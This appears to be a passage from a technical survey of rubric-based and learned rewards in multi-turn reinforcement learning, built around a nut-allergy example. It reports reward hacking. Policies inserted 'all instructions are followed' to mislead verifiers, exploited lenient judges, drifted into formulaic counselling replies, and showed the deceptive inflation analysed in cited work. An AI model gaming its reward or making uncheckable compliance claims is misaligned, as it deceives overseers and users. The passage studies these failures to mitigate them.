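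He and colleagues' rubric writer has an F1 score of 0.79, which gives a rough idea of how often constraints go missing. Their multi-turn dialogues have about six criteria each. If the score means that the writer finds 79% of the experts' criteria, and its misses are independent, it would find all six in only 24% of dialogues. Some of the missing criteria may be trivial. But the paper doesn't break the score down by turn, so a writer could reach 0.79 by covering the last request thoroughly and missing most of what the user said earlier.

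*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in generated rubrics before training starts. A simple check for early constraints would be to delete turn 1, write the rubric again and see whether the criterion about nuts disappears. If the two rubrics are the same, the writer probably wasn't using turn 1.

### Constraints the user changed

Copying every early constraint into the rubric would solve the problem of missed constraints only if users never changed their minds. *ComplexIF* assumes they never do, since each of its constraints applies until the end of the conversation.

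If the user says in turn 12 that the allergy is only to peanuts, the first criterion should become "contains no peanuts". An 80-word almond cake recipe with exact quantities would then meet every criterion and score 1, ahead of the posset's 0.92. Under the old criterion, the cake recipe would score only 0.58. The updated rubric shouldn't penalise the posset for containing no nuts, because the user can eat other nuts but hasn't asked for them.

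In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well assistants handle such changes. They used 414 tasks in maths, coding, database queries and tool use, and revealed the details of each over several turns. In some versions, the user asked for clarification or proposed a change partway through, then accepted or rejected it. The table shows average accuracy for eight models.

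| How the assistant receives the task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7 |
| Over several turns | 55.4 |
| Over several turns, with two clarifications | 51.0 |
| Over several turns, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9 |
| Over several turns, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4 |

A rejected change lowered scores by 8.1 points, even though it should not affect the answer. An accepted change lowered them by only 5.5 points. About half of the 8.1-point drop may come from the extra messages alone, because harmless clarifications lowered scores by 4.4 points. The new errors often contained the rejected or outdated detail, which suggests that the models treated anything the user had mentioned as if it still applied.

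These results are about assistants, but a rubric writer has to read the same kind of dialogue and could make the same mistake. If the user says, "Should we forget the word limit? No, let's keep it," a careless writer might drop the limit from the rubric. Accuracy was 90.9% when a single message directly stated the updated task. This suggests why a correct rubric would help, since it gives the judge a similar up-to-date list of requirements in one place.

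*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in longer conversations. Assistants' accuracy fell by more than 9% when users added or replaced constraints during the conversation.

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested whether a small model can list the constraints that still apply in a conversation. In its dialogues of four to eight turns, the user adds, changes and withdraws constraints such as a word limit. At every turn, Llama-3.1-8B had to list the constraints in force and, separately, those that no longer applied. Without training, its lists were exactly right 0.3% of the time. After fine-tuning, they were exactly right 98% of the time for kinds of constraints it had trained on, but only 53% when six of the 18 kinds were new. Exact match is a strict standard, but a rubric writer would constantly encounter new kinds of constraints.

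They also tested how to handle withdrawn rules. An untrained assistant followed 13% of them. When its prompt contained a correct list of the rules, with the withdrawn ones under a "do not follow" heading, it followed 38%. When the list contained only the current rules, it followed 15% of the withdrawn ones. If judges react like assistants, a rubric should leave out withdrawn constraints, because a line such as "The user no longer has a tree-nut allergy" could make a judge think more about tree nuts.

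### Policies that exploit the rubric

A rubric with the right constraints can still be a bad reward, because a policy learns to satisfy the judge's interpretation of them. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the assistant started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the verifier. The team added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against replies that break off mid-sentence, and reported that this solved the problem in their experiments.

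Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem on medical and science questions, though not specifically in long conversations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the policy had just started to get credit for. The table shows how much of this new credit, weighted by importance, all three models rejected.

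| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The wrong verdicts were of three types, each making up about a third of the cases. Sometimes the verifier accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion. A compound criterion such as "contains no nuts and has at most 80 words" makes this error more likely, so it is better split in two. In other cases, the verifier gave credit for something the reply only implied, or for a related topic instead of the required one. For example, a recipe that said "adapt this to any allergies" could get credit for being safe.

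Problems remained even with a better verifier. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content was responsible. Criteria that reward a reply for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that forbid something or require the verifier to check a fact carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This evidence is only correlational, since the team didn't retrain the model with different weights.

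The imbalance is a particular problem for early constraints, which are often prohibitions or limits. If the allergy and the word limit together had 8.6% of the weight, a reply that broke both could still score 91%. The policy could also gain more by adding serving suggestions and storage tips than by staying under 80 words.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make a rubric harder to exploit by removing a random share of its criteria at every training step. They keep at least three criteria and score all replies to the same prompt on the ones that remain. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

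They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same replies. Without dropout, Claude's scores rose and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. The table shows Claude's scores (%) for the 8-billion-parameter model on new medical and science questions.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late in training | Science, best | Science, late in training |
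|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline and hardly changes the best score, so a developer who can regularly check the model with a strong judge might do nearly as well by stopping training early instead. Late in training, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results on the medical questions than dropping none. Each condition had only one training run.

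A drawback of dropout is that it can remove early constraints. At a rate of 40%, it removes two of the five criteria in the dessert rubric. In one step out of ten, those two are the allergy and the word limit, and the almond cake gets the higher reward. If the user had never set a word limit, the rubric would have four criteria. Dropout would then remove the allergy criterion in a quarter of the steps, and the almond cake would get the higher reward in all of them.

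Yang and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this. Dropout adds the most noise when a reply's advantage depends on a single criterion. They regard this as useful because the advantage gained from a shortcut often depends on one criterion, but so can the advantage of a reply that accounts for an allergy mentioned in turn 1. Their results are somewhat reassuring. At the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with half of the criteria dropped met 44.0% of the medical criteria on context awareness, compared with 31.3% without dropout. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was only half a point.

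Repeating a constraint in different words would make ordinary dropout less likely to remove it entirely. At a rate of 50%, two independently dropped criteria about nuts would both disappear in about a quarter of the steps, while a single criterion would disappear in half. But a repeated criterion also keeps rewarding the same shortcut, so Yang and colleagues developed a version that drops similar criteria together. It outperformed ordinary dropout in their tests, but it would remove both criteria about nuts at once. Developers could instead exempt the allergy criteria and apply dropout only to criteria such as clear explanations and exact quantities.

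## What a policy learns from a reward model that misses the history

When a reward model ranks the almond cake above the lemon posset, the policy learns to write the almond cake answer more often. The size of that increase depends on the gap between the two scores and on the penalty for drifting from the original model.

### The policy that training aims for

The reward is the reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio between the policy π and its frozen earlier copy π₀. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Lambert defines as the expected log-ratio between two distributions. For each history, training therefore tries to maximise

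average of r(h, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The best policy is

π*(y | h) = π₀(y | h) · e^(r(h, y) / β) / Z(h)

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z(h) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than π*.

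For two replies A and B to the same history, Z(h) cancels:

π*(A | h) / π*(B | h) = π₀(A | h) / π₀(B | h) · e^((r(h, A) − r(h, B)) / β)

Training multiplies the original odds by a factor that depends only on the score gap and β.

### From 80% to 35%

Suppose 80% of the original model's dessert recipes respect the allergy, which is odds of 4 to 1. The reward model doesn't account for the allergy and scores the richer almond recipes 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, training divides the odds by e², or about 7.39. The new odds are 0.54 to 1, so 35% of the trained model's recipes respect the allergy.

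If the user asks for food in five turns and whether each reply complies is independent of the others, the chance that all five replies are safe falls from 33% to 0.5%. The table shows the effect of other penalty strengths.

| β | One reply complies (%) | All five comply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 33 |
| 2 | 71 | 18 |
| 1 | 60 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | Below 0.001 |

Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so these figures are limits, not forecasts.

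Compliance falls because the reward model ignores the allergy and also scores almond recipes higher for something else, such as detail. If it scored both recipes the same, compliance would stay at 80%. A reward model that favoured short, plain recipes would raise compliance, but it would also push the policy towards them for users who can eat nuts and want detail.

The optimal policy still takes the allergy into account, because π₀ does. Suppose the original model suggests a nut-free dessert to 80% of users with an allergy and 10% of other users. After training, the model suggests one to 35% and 1.5% of them, respectively. The allergy multiplies the odds of a nut-free dessert by about 36 before and after training, but the reward now outweighs the allergy's effect.

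The gap can also come from truncation. If one in ten users has an allergy and truncation removes every mention of it, a reward model trained with Bradley-Terry scores the posset 2.2 points below the almond recipe. With β = 0.5, compliance for users with an allergy then falls from 80% to 5%. Average satisfaction could still rise, because most users get the dessert they prefer.

Best-of-N selection has the same problem, even though it doesn't train the policy. If the reward model always scores almond recipes higher, the selected reply is safe only if all N candidates are. That happens 41% of the time with four candidates and 17% with eight.

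### Rewards based on part of the evidence

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF when the human evaluator sees only part of what happens. Training then favours policies whose behaviour looks good to the evaluator, and the paper proves that these policies show at least one of two failures. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its behaviour look better than it is. In overjustification, it gives up some actual performance to make a good impression.

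If a reward model receives only the last two turns, a policy might learn to introduce an almond cake with "This fits everything you told me", which the reward model can't check. It might also learn to repeat the user's allergy in every reply to keep it within those two turns, using up part of the user's 80-word limit.

*CoRe* (2026) documents a policy exploiting a cut-off input in video search. A language model rewrites search queries, and the reward depends on how well a relevance model matches the rewritten query to videos. The relevance model received only the start of each query, up to a fixed number of tokens. During a pilot, the policy learned to add clauses that covered several possible meanings, which raised the reward slightly. Text beyond the limit did not affect the reward, so the reward did not fall when queries became too long. In this case, the relevance model was missing the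 end of the policy's own output rather than earlier conversation history.

Policies can also learn to ignore a request even when it is in the reward model's input. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a trained policy that wrote at length about Caribbean travel but left out the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user had asked for in the prompt.

### Mistakes that enter the history

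In single-turn training, the policy writes one reply to a recorded history. In use, it must continue from its own earlier replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* calls this mismatch covariate shift. Suppose the recorded assistant suggested safe biscuits in turn 7, but the trained policy suggests almond biscuits. By turn 8, the conversation contains a mistake, and perhaps a complaint, that was not in the recording used for training.

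A mistake can also make the next one more likely. Suppose, with invented rates, that the original model complies 80% of the time after a safe reply but only 40% of the time after an unsafe one. It then complies in the fifth reply 67% of the time. If training gives unsafe replies the same 1-point advantage at every turn, with β = 0.5, the two rates fall to 35% and 8%, and compliance in the fifth reply falls to 11%. A fixed error in the reward can therefore do more damage late in a conversation.

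Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a general limit on the effect of such changes. Let εᵢ measure how much the trained policy's choices differ from those of the policy behind the recorded conversations at turn i, and let R be the largest possible reward per turn. Over H turns, counted from 0, the difference in the two policies' total reward is at most

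R · Σᵢ (H − i) · εᵢ

A change in turn i has weight H − i because it can affect that turn and every later one. If ε is the same in every turn, the sum is ε · H(H + 1)/2, so going from five turns to twenty raises the limit fourteenfold, from 15ε to 210ε.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that errors grow this fast. With rewards between −R and R, two policies' totals over twenty turns can't differ by more than 40R, and the bound exceeds that once the policy moves about 10% of its probability to different replies. The bound also doesn't show whether the trained policy is better or worse than the recorded one.

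A policy may also repeat a mistake after the user objects. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to single-turn reinforcement learning, which narrows the range of answers a policy gives. If a policy can't learn from feedback, the probability that two attempts give the same answer is the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers, which rises as probability concentrates on fewer answers. In the example with β = 0.2, where 97% of recipes contain almonds, two independent attempts would both contain almonds about 95% of the time.

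### Simulated users

Training on the policy's own conversations exposes it to its mistakes, but someone has to write the user's messages, and developers usually have another language model do this. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for differences between simulated and real users. They also found that ordinary simulators often accept wrong answers or give away the right one. A policy trained with an agreeable simulator might learn that suggesting almond cake has no consequences, because the simulated user thanks it and moves on.

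Their solution is to first train the simulator on real human conversations. Policies trained interactively did better than those trained on recorded histories, and the more realistic simulators improved them further. The reward in these experiments came from comparing the final answer with a reference, so the policies had no learned preference model to exploit.

Simulated users also stop following early constraints. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier research in which a language model learned to teach simulated students with assigned learning styles. The teacher could easily persuade a student to switch to a style that was easier to teach, which raised the teacher's reward without improving its teaching.

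In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulator kept earning high rewards while its real competence declined. Making the simulator's messages more varied reduced the problem. But changing the user's messages can't correct a reward model that ignores the allergy, because a realistic user's complaint about the almonds would help only if it affected the score.

### One reward for several replies

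Conversation-level rewards make it harder to identify the reply that caused a problem. Suppose the four replies in a conversation score 2, 2, −2 and 2, and the third loses points because it contains almonds. The conversation averages 1, so if the other sampled conversations average 0.5, training makes all four replies more probable, including the third.

Over many samples, training still discourages the almond reply, because a safe reply in its place would have raised the average score. But the other replies add noise. If their scores vary independently by the same amount, the number of samples needed to detect a given difference in one reply's score grows roughly in proportion to the number of other replies. Identifying one bad reply among twenty therefore takes about six times as many samples as identifying one among four.

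*SimpleTIR* (2025), which trains models to use tools over several turns, describes the opposite error. When an attempt fails in its last turns, the correct early steps also receive a negative reward, which pushes the policy towards finishing in one turn.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) distinguishes a reward for the final outcome, a single reward that adds up all the steps, and a separate reward for each turn. Separate rewards allow finer methods such as reward-to-go, an option in *UserRL* (2025). Reward-to-go credits each turn with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, usually discounting rewards from distant turns. Without a discount, the four replies in the example get 4, 2, 0 and 2, so the almond reply gets the least credit.

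The scores a reward model learns to give each utterance can make a large difference to the policy. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents for role-played negotiations and other social tasks, and GPT-4o graded how well they reached their goals. An agent that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76 out of 10. Its score fell to 5.61 after further training with a reward model that had learned to give every utterance the conversation's overall score. When the reward model had instead learned from estimates of each utterance's contribution, the further training raised the score from 6.76 to 7.21.

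Another problem with averaging scores across turns is that the reward then includes c(h), the part of the score that depends only on the history, even though final-turn pairs never constrained it. In multi-turn training, the histories differ after the first reply, so c(h) no longer cancels.

Suppose the reward model adds 2 points to every reply that comes after a thank-you from the user. A policy that gets thanked after its first reply earns those points on the next three, which raises a four-reply average by 1.5 even if the replies are no better. The policy could learn to steer conversations towards histories that raise its scores. Training on pairs of whole conversations, as MUSIC does, would at least give the reward model some evidence about c(h).

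### Reward hacking in counselling conversations

The most detailed experiment on this kind of training uses mental health conversations. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write a counsellor's next reply, using 10,000 samples from real multi-turn conversations. The reward came from a Bradley-Terry model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences.

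The team also trained a policy to write short stories with a different reward model. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 replies to each of 32 prompts per step. To detect reward hacking, they compared the reward with scores on outside benchmarks. In MindEval, the counselling benchmark, the policy talks to 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and an LLM judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench, the story benchmark, uses a scale from 0 to 100.

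| Training | MindEval, best | MindEval, late | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

"Late" is the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200, and Dynalize is the team's fix. When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while both benchmark scores fell from their peaks. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations, and their ratings showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on one judge's preferences.

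The policy increasingly used a few formulas. At first, almost none of its counselling replies began with "Okay", but by the end about 60% did. More than 90% of the final replies had at least one of 20 undesirable features, such as asking several questions at once or explaining psychology unprompted, and the average reply had more than four of these features. In the story experiment, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

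MindEval's rating for natural, unformulaic communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, which accounts for about half of the overall decline. Its rating for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

Some replies also misread the conversation. One user mentioned meeting their wife after her dental appointment that day and having ice cream. The policy called this a fond memory and asked, "What was she like on that first date?" But other replies used the history extensively. When a user wrote that all they could do was pray, the policy brought up their grandfather's health and something due on Thursday. Forgetting earlier turns therefore doesn't fully explain the hacking in this experiment.

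### Penalties that change during training

Dynalize adds penalties to the reward as new habits appear:

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies with their scores, each marked as better or worse than the average for its prompt.
2. It looks for bad habits in the higher-scoring replies and can add one penalty to the list. The habit has to appear in replies to at least two prompts, and another check rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones.
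3. A smaller model checks every new reply against the whole list.
4. The program removes a penalty once no sampled reply triggers it.

The new reward is

r(h, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that the reply triggers)

The reward model still supplies most of the reward, so the penalties don't have to define a good reply. The first two steps run in the background during training, although checking every reply takes extra computation.

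At the end of training, this method was ahead by 0.45 points on MindEval and 4.8 points on EQ-Bench. Its peak scores were also higher, so it does more than delay the decline. The counselling policy's original reward averaged 0.92 late in training, only slightly below the 1.00 reached without penalties. Its replies averaged fewer than two of the undesirable features. These results come from one run per condition.

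The method can react only after a habit has appeared in several replies. This works for a repeated word like "Okay", but a forgotten constraint may be harder to find. One reply might contain nuts, another might exceed a word limit, and a third might schedule dessert before the main course. These errors look different even though they all come from neglecting the early turns. GLM 5.2 would also need the full history to recognise the pattern.

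### Four replies instead of one

Single-turn training can hide repetition because the reward model scores each reply without the policy's other replies in its input. One reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless. When the input is a conversation that includes the policy's own earlier replies, the reward model could lower the score for repeating the same opening.

Baldo and colleagues tested whether this prevents reward hacking. The policy continued a recorded conversation for up to four replies, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash playing the patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation up to that point, and training used the average score as the reward for every reply. *MUSE* (2026), which trains simulated users, also averages a reward model's scores over a conversation.

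The result was much the same as in single-turn training. MindEval scores rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. With Dynalize, the scores stayed high. Dynalize counted each penalty once per conversation, even if several replies triggered it. The team shows these results as curves, without exact scores.

The multi-turn run produced 13 penalties, some for the same habits as before, such as asking several questions at once. One penalty is for replies that seem to belong to a different conversation, and another is for replies that repeat many details the user has already given. A reward model that favours such recaps may be rewarding signs of attention to the history, whether or not the reply uses that history well.

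Multi-turn training didn't prevent reward hacking in this experiment. We can't conclude that a lack of context caused the hacking, because the reward model received the full conversation up to each reply and the team never ran a version with a shorter history. MindEval also doesn't measure whether replies follow early constraints. The hacking could have come from features of single replies, the averaging of scores, differences in c(h) or a combination of these.

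### A retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from replies written during training. In each pair, the chosen reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter, while the rejected reply to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples.

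The new reward model was right on 78.61% of the test set, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When a policy was trained against it, reward still rose while MindEval scores fell. Most of the policy's habits were new. The old reward model had encouraged long replies, but the new one led to some that were far too short, such as "Night." at the end of a conversation.

A reward model's accuracy on existing pairs is weak evidence of how well it will work when a policy is trained against it. The test set contains a fixed selection of replies, while the policy keeps producing new ones and training reinforces whichever score highly. A reward model could also pass a test on nut allergies and still fail to penalise replies that break a constraint the test doesn't cover.

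### Experiments that change what the reward covers

No published study seems to have trained policies against the same learned reward model with and without the early history. Several studies come close, but they change something else.

Yu and colleagues varied how much of the conversation a language model was given when it labelled each utterance. When the labeller had only the preceding dialogue, the trained agent scored 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 of the agent that had only imitated GPT-4o. When the labeller had the whole conversation, the agent scored 7.81. In both cases, the reward model itself received only the dialogue up to the current utterance. Missing context in the labels can therefore remove the entire benefit of training, although the labeller here lacked the later dialogue rather than the history.

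GPT-4o's grades may also overstate some of the gains. GPT-4o gave the full method 7.81 and a version that rewarded only goal completion 7.21, whereas human raters gave them 5.89 and 5.80.

*CollabLLM* (2025) also bases rewards on simulated future turns. For a document-editing task, it compared rewards based only on the immediate reply with rewards based on one, two or three further turns. Simulating further turns improved the results, and simulating more of them generally helped more.

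*History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (2025) includes the dialogue's history in the reward by combining attention signals from all turns, though attention is not a learned judgment of quality.

The best evidence that a reward can preserve an early constraint comes from the study of simulated personas. An LLM judge checked every line against the persona description given at the start of the conversation, and the result became the reward. Consistency improved by 20.6% for simulated students, 37.6% for patients and 58.5% for open-ended conversation partners, and it remained high in dialogues of up to 60 turns. However, the judge always had the description in its prompt, so the study doesn't show what would happen without it. The same kind of judge measured the improvement, although human ratings of ten dialogues agreed with it.

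There is even less evidence that learned rewards cause policies to contradict themselves. *ICPO* (2026) reports that training made models answer vague questions too confidently instead of asking for clarification, but the reward checked for correct answers and didn't use a preference model. Baldo and colleagues penalised replies unrelated to the user's last message, among other habits, but they don't attribute those replies to missing context.

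### An experiment that would isolate the history

A direct test would give the policy the full conversation in every condition and change only the reward model's input. Each conversation would have two versions, one with a constraint such as the nut allergy and one without it. Researchers would train three policies with the same reward model, which would receive the full history for the first, the history without the constraint for the second, and the history without an unrelated sentence of similar length for the third. The third policy would show whether removing text affects training regardless of what the text says.

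Suppose compliance starts at 80%, unsafe replies score 1 point higher on their other qualities, and β is 0.5. If the reward model takes the allergy into account, it deducts 3 points from replies that include nuts. The formula predicts the following compliance after training.

| Reward model's input | It uses the allergy (%) | It ignores the allergy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 99.5 | 35 |
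| Without the allergy | 35 | 35 |
| Without an unrelated sentence | 99.5 | 35 |

The difference in compliance between the first two rows would measure the effect of the missing text. If compliance fell equally in both, the reward model would be failing to account for the allergy even when it was in the input, and a larger context window wouldn't help. Researchers could measure the actual score gaps before training, use them to predict compliance, and compare the predictions with the results.

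The outcome measure has to be independent of the reward model. A program can count words, and a judge with the allergy stated in its prompt can check recipes for nuts. The test set also has to include conversations without the allergy, because otherwise a policy that stopped putting nuts in any recipe would get a perfect score.

The experiment should place the constraint 1, 5 and 19 turns before the request and use several training runs per condition. Repeating it with the policy writing all the later replies would show how much the policy's own mistakes add. A reward model trained on full conversations might perform poorly on shortened histories because the format is unfamiliar, so researchers could also train a separate one on shortened histories, as developers who use short windows throughout would. Best-of-N selection with the same three inputs would be an easier first step because it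 requires no policy training.
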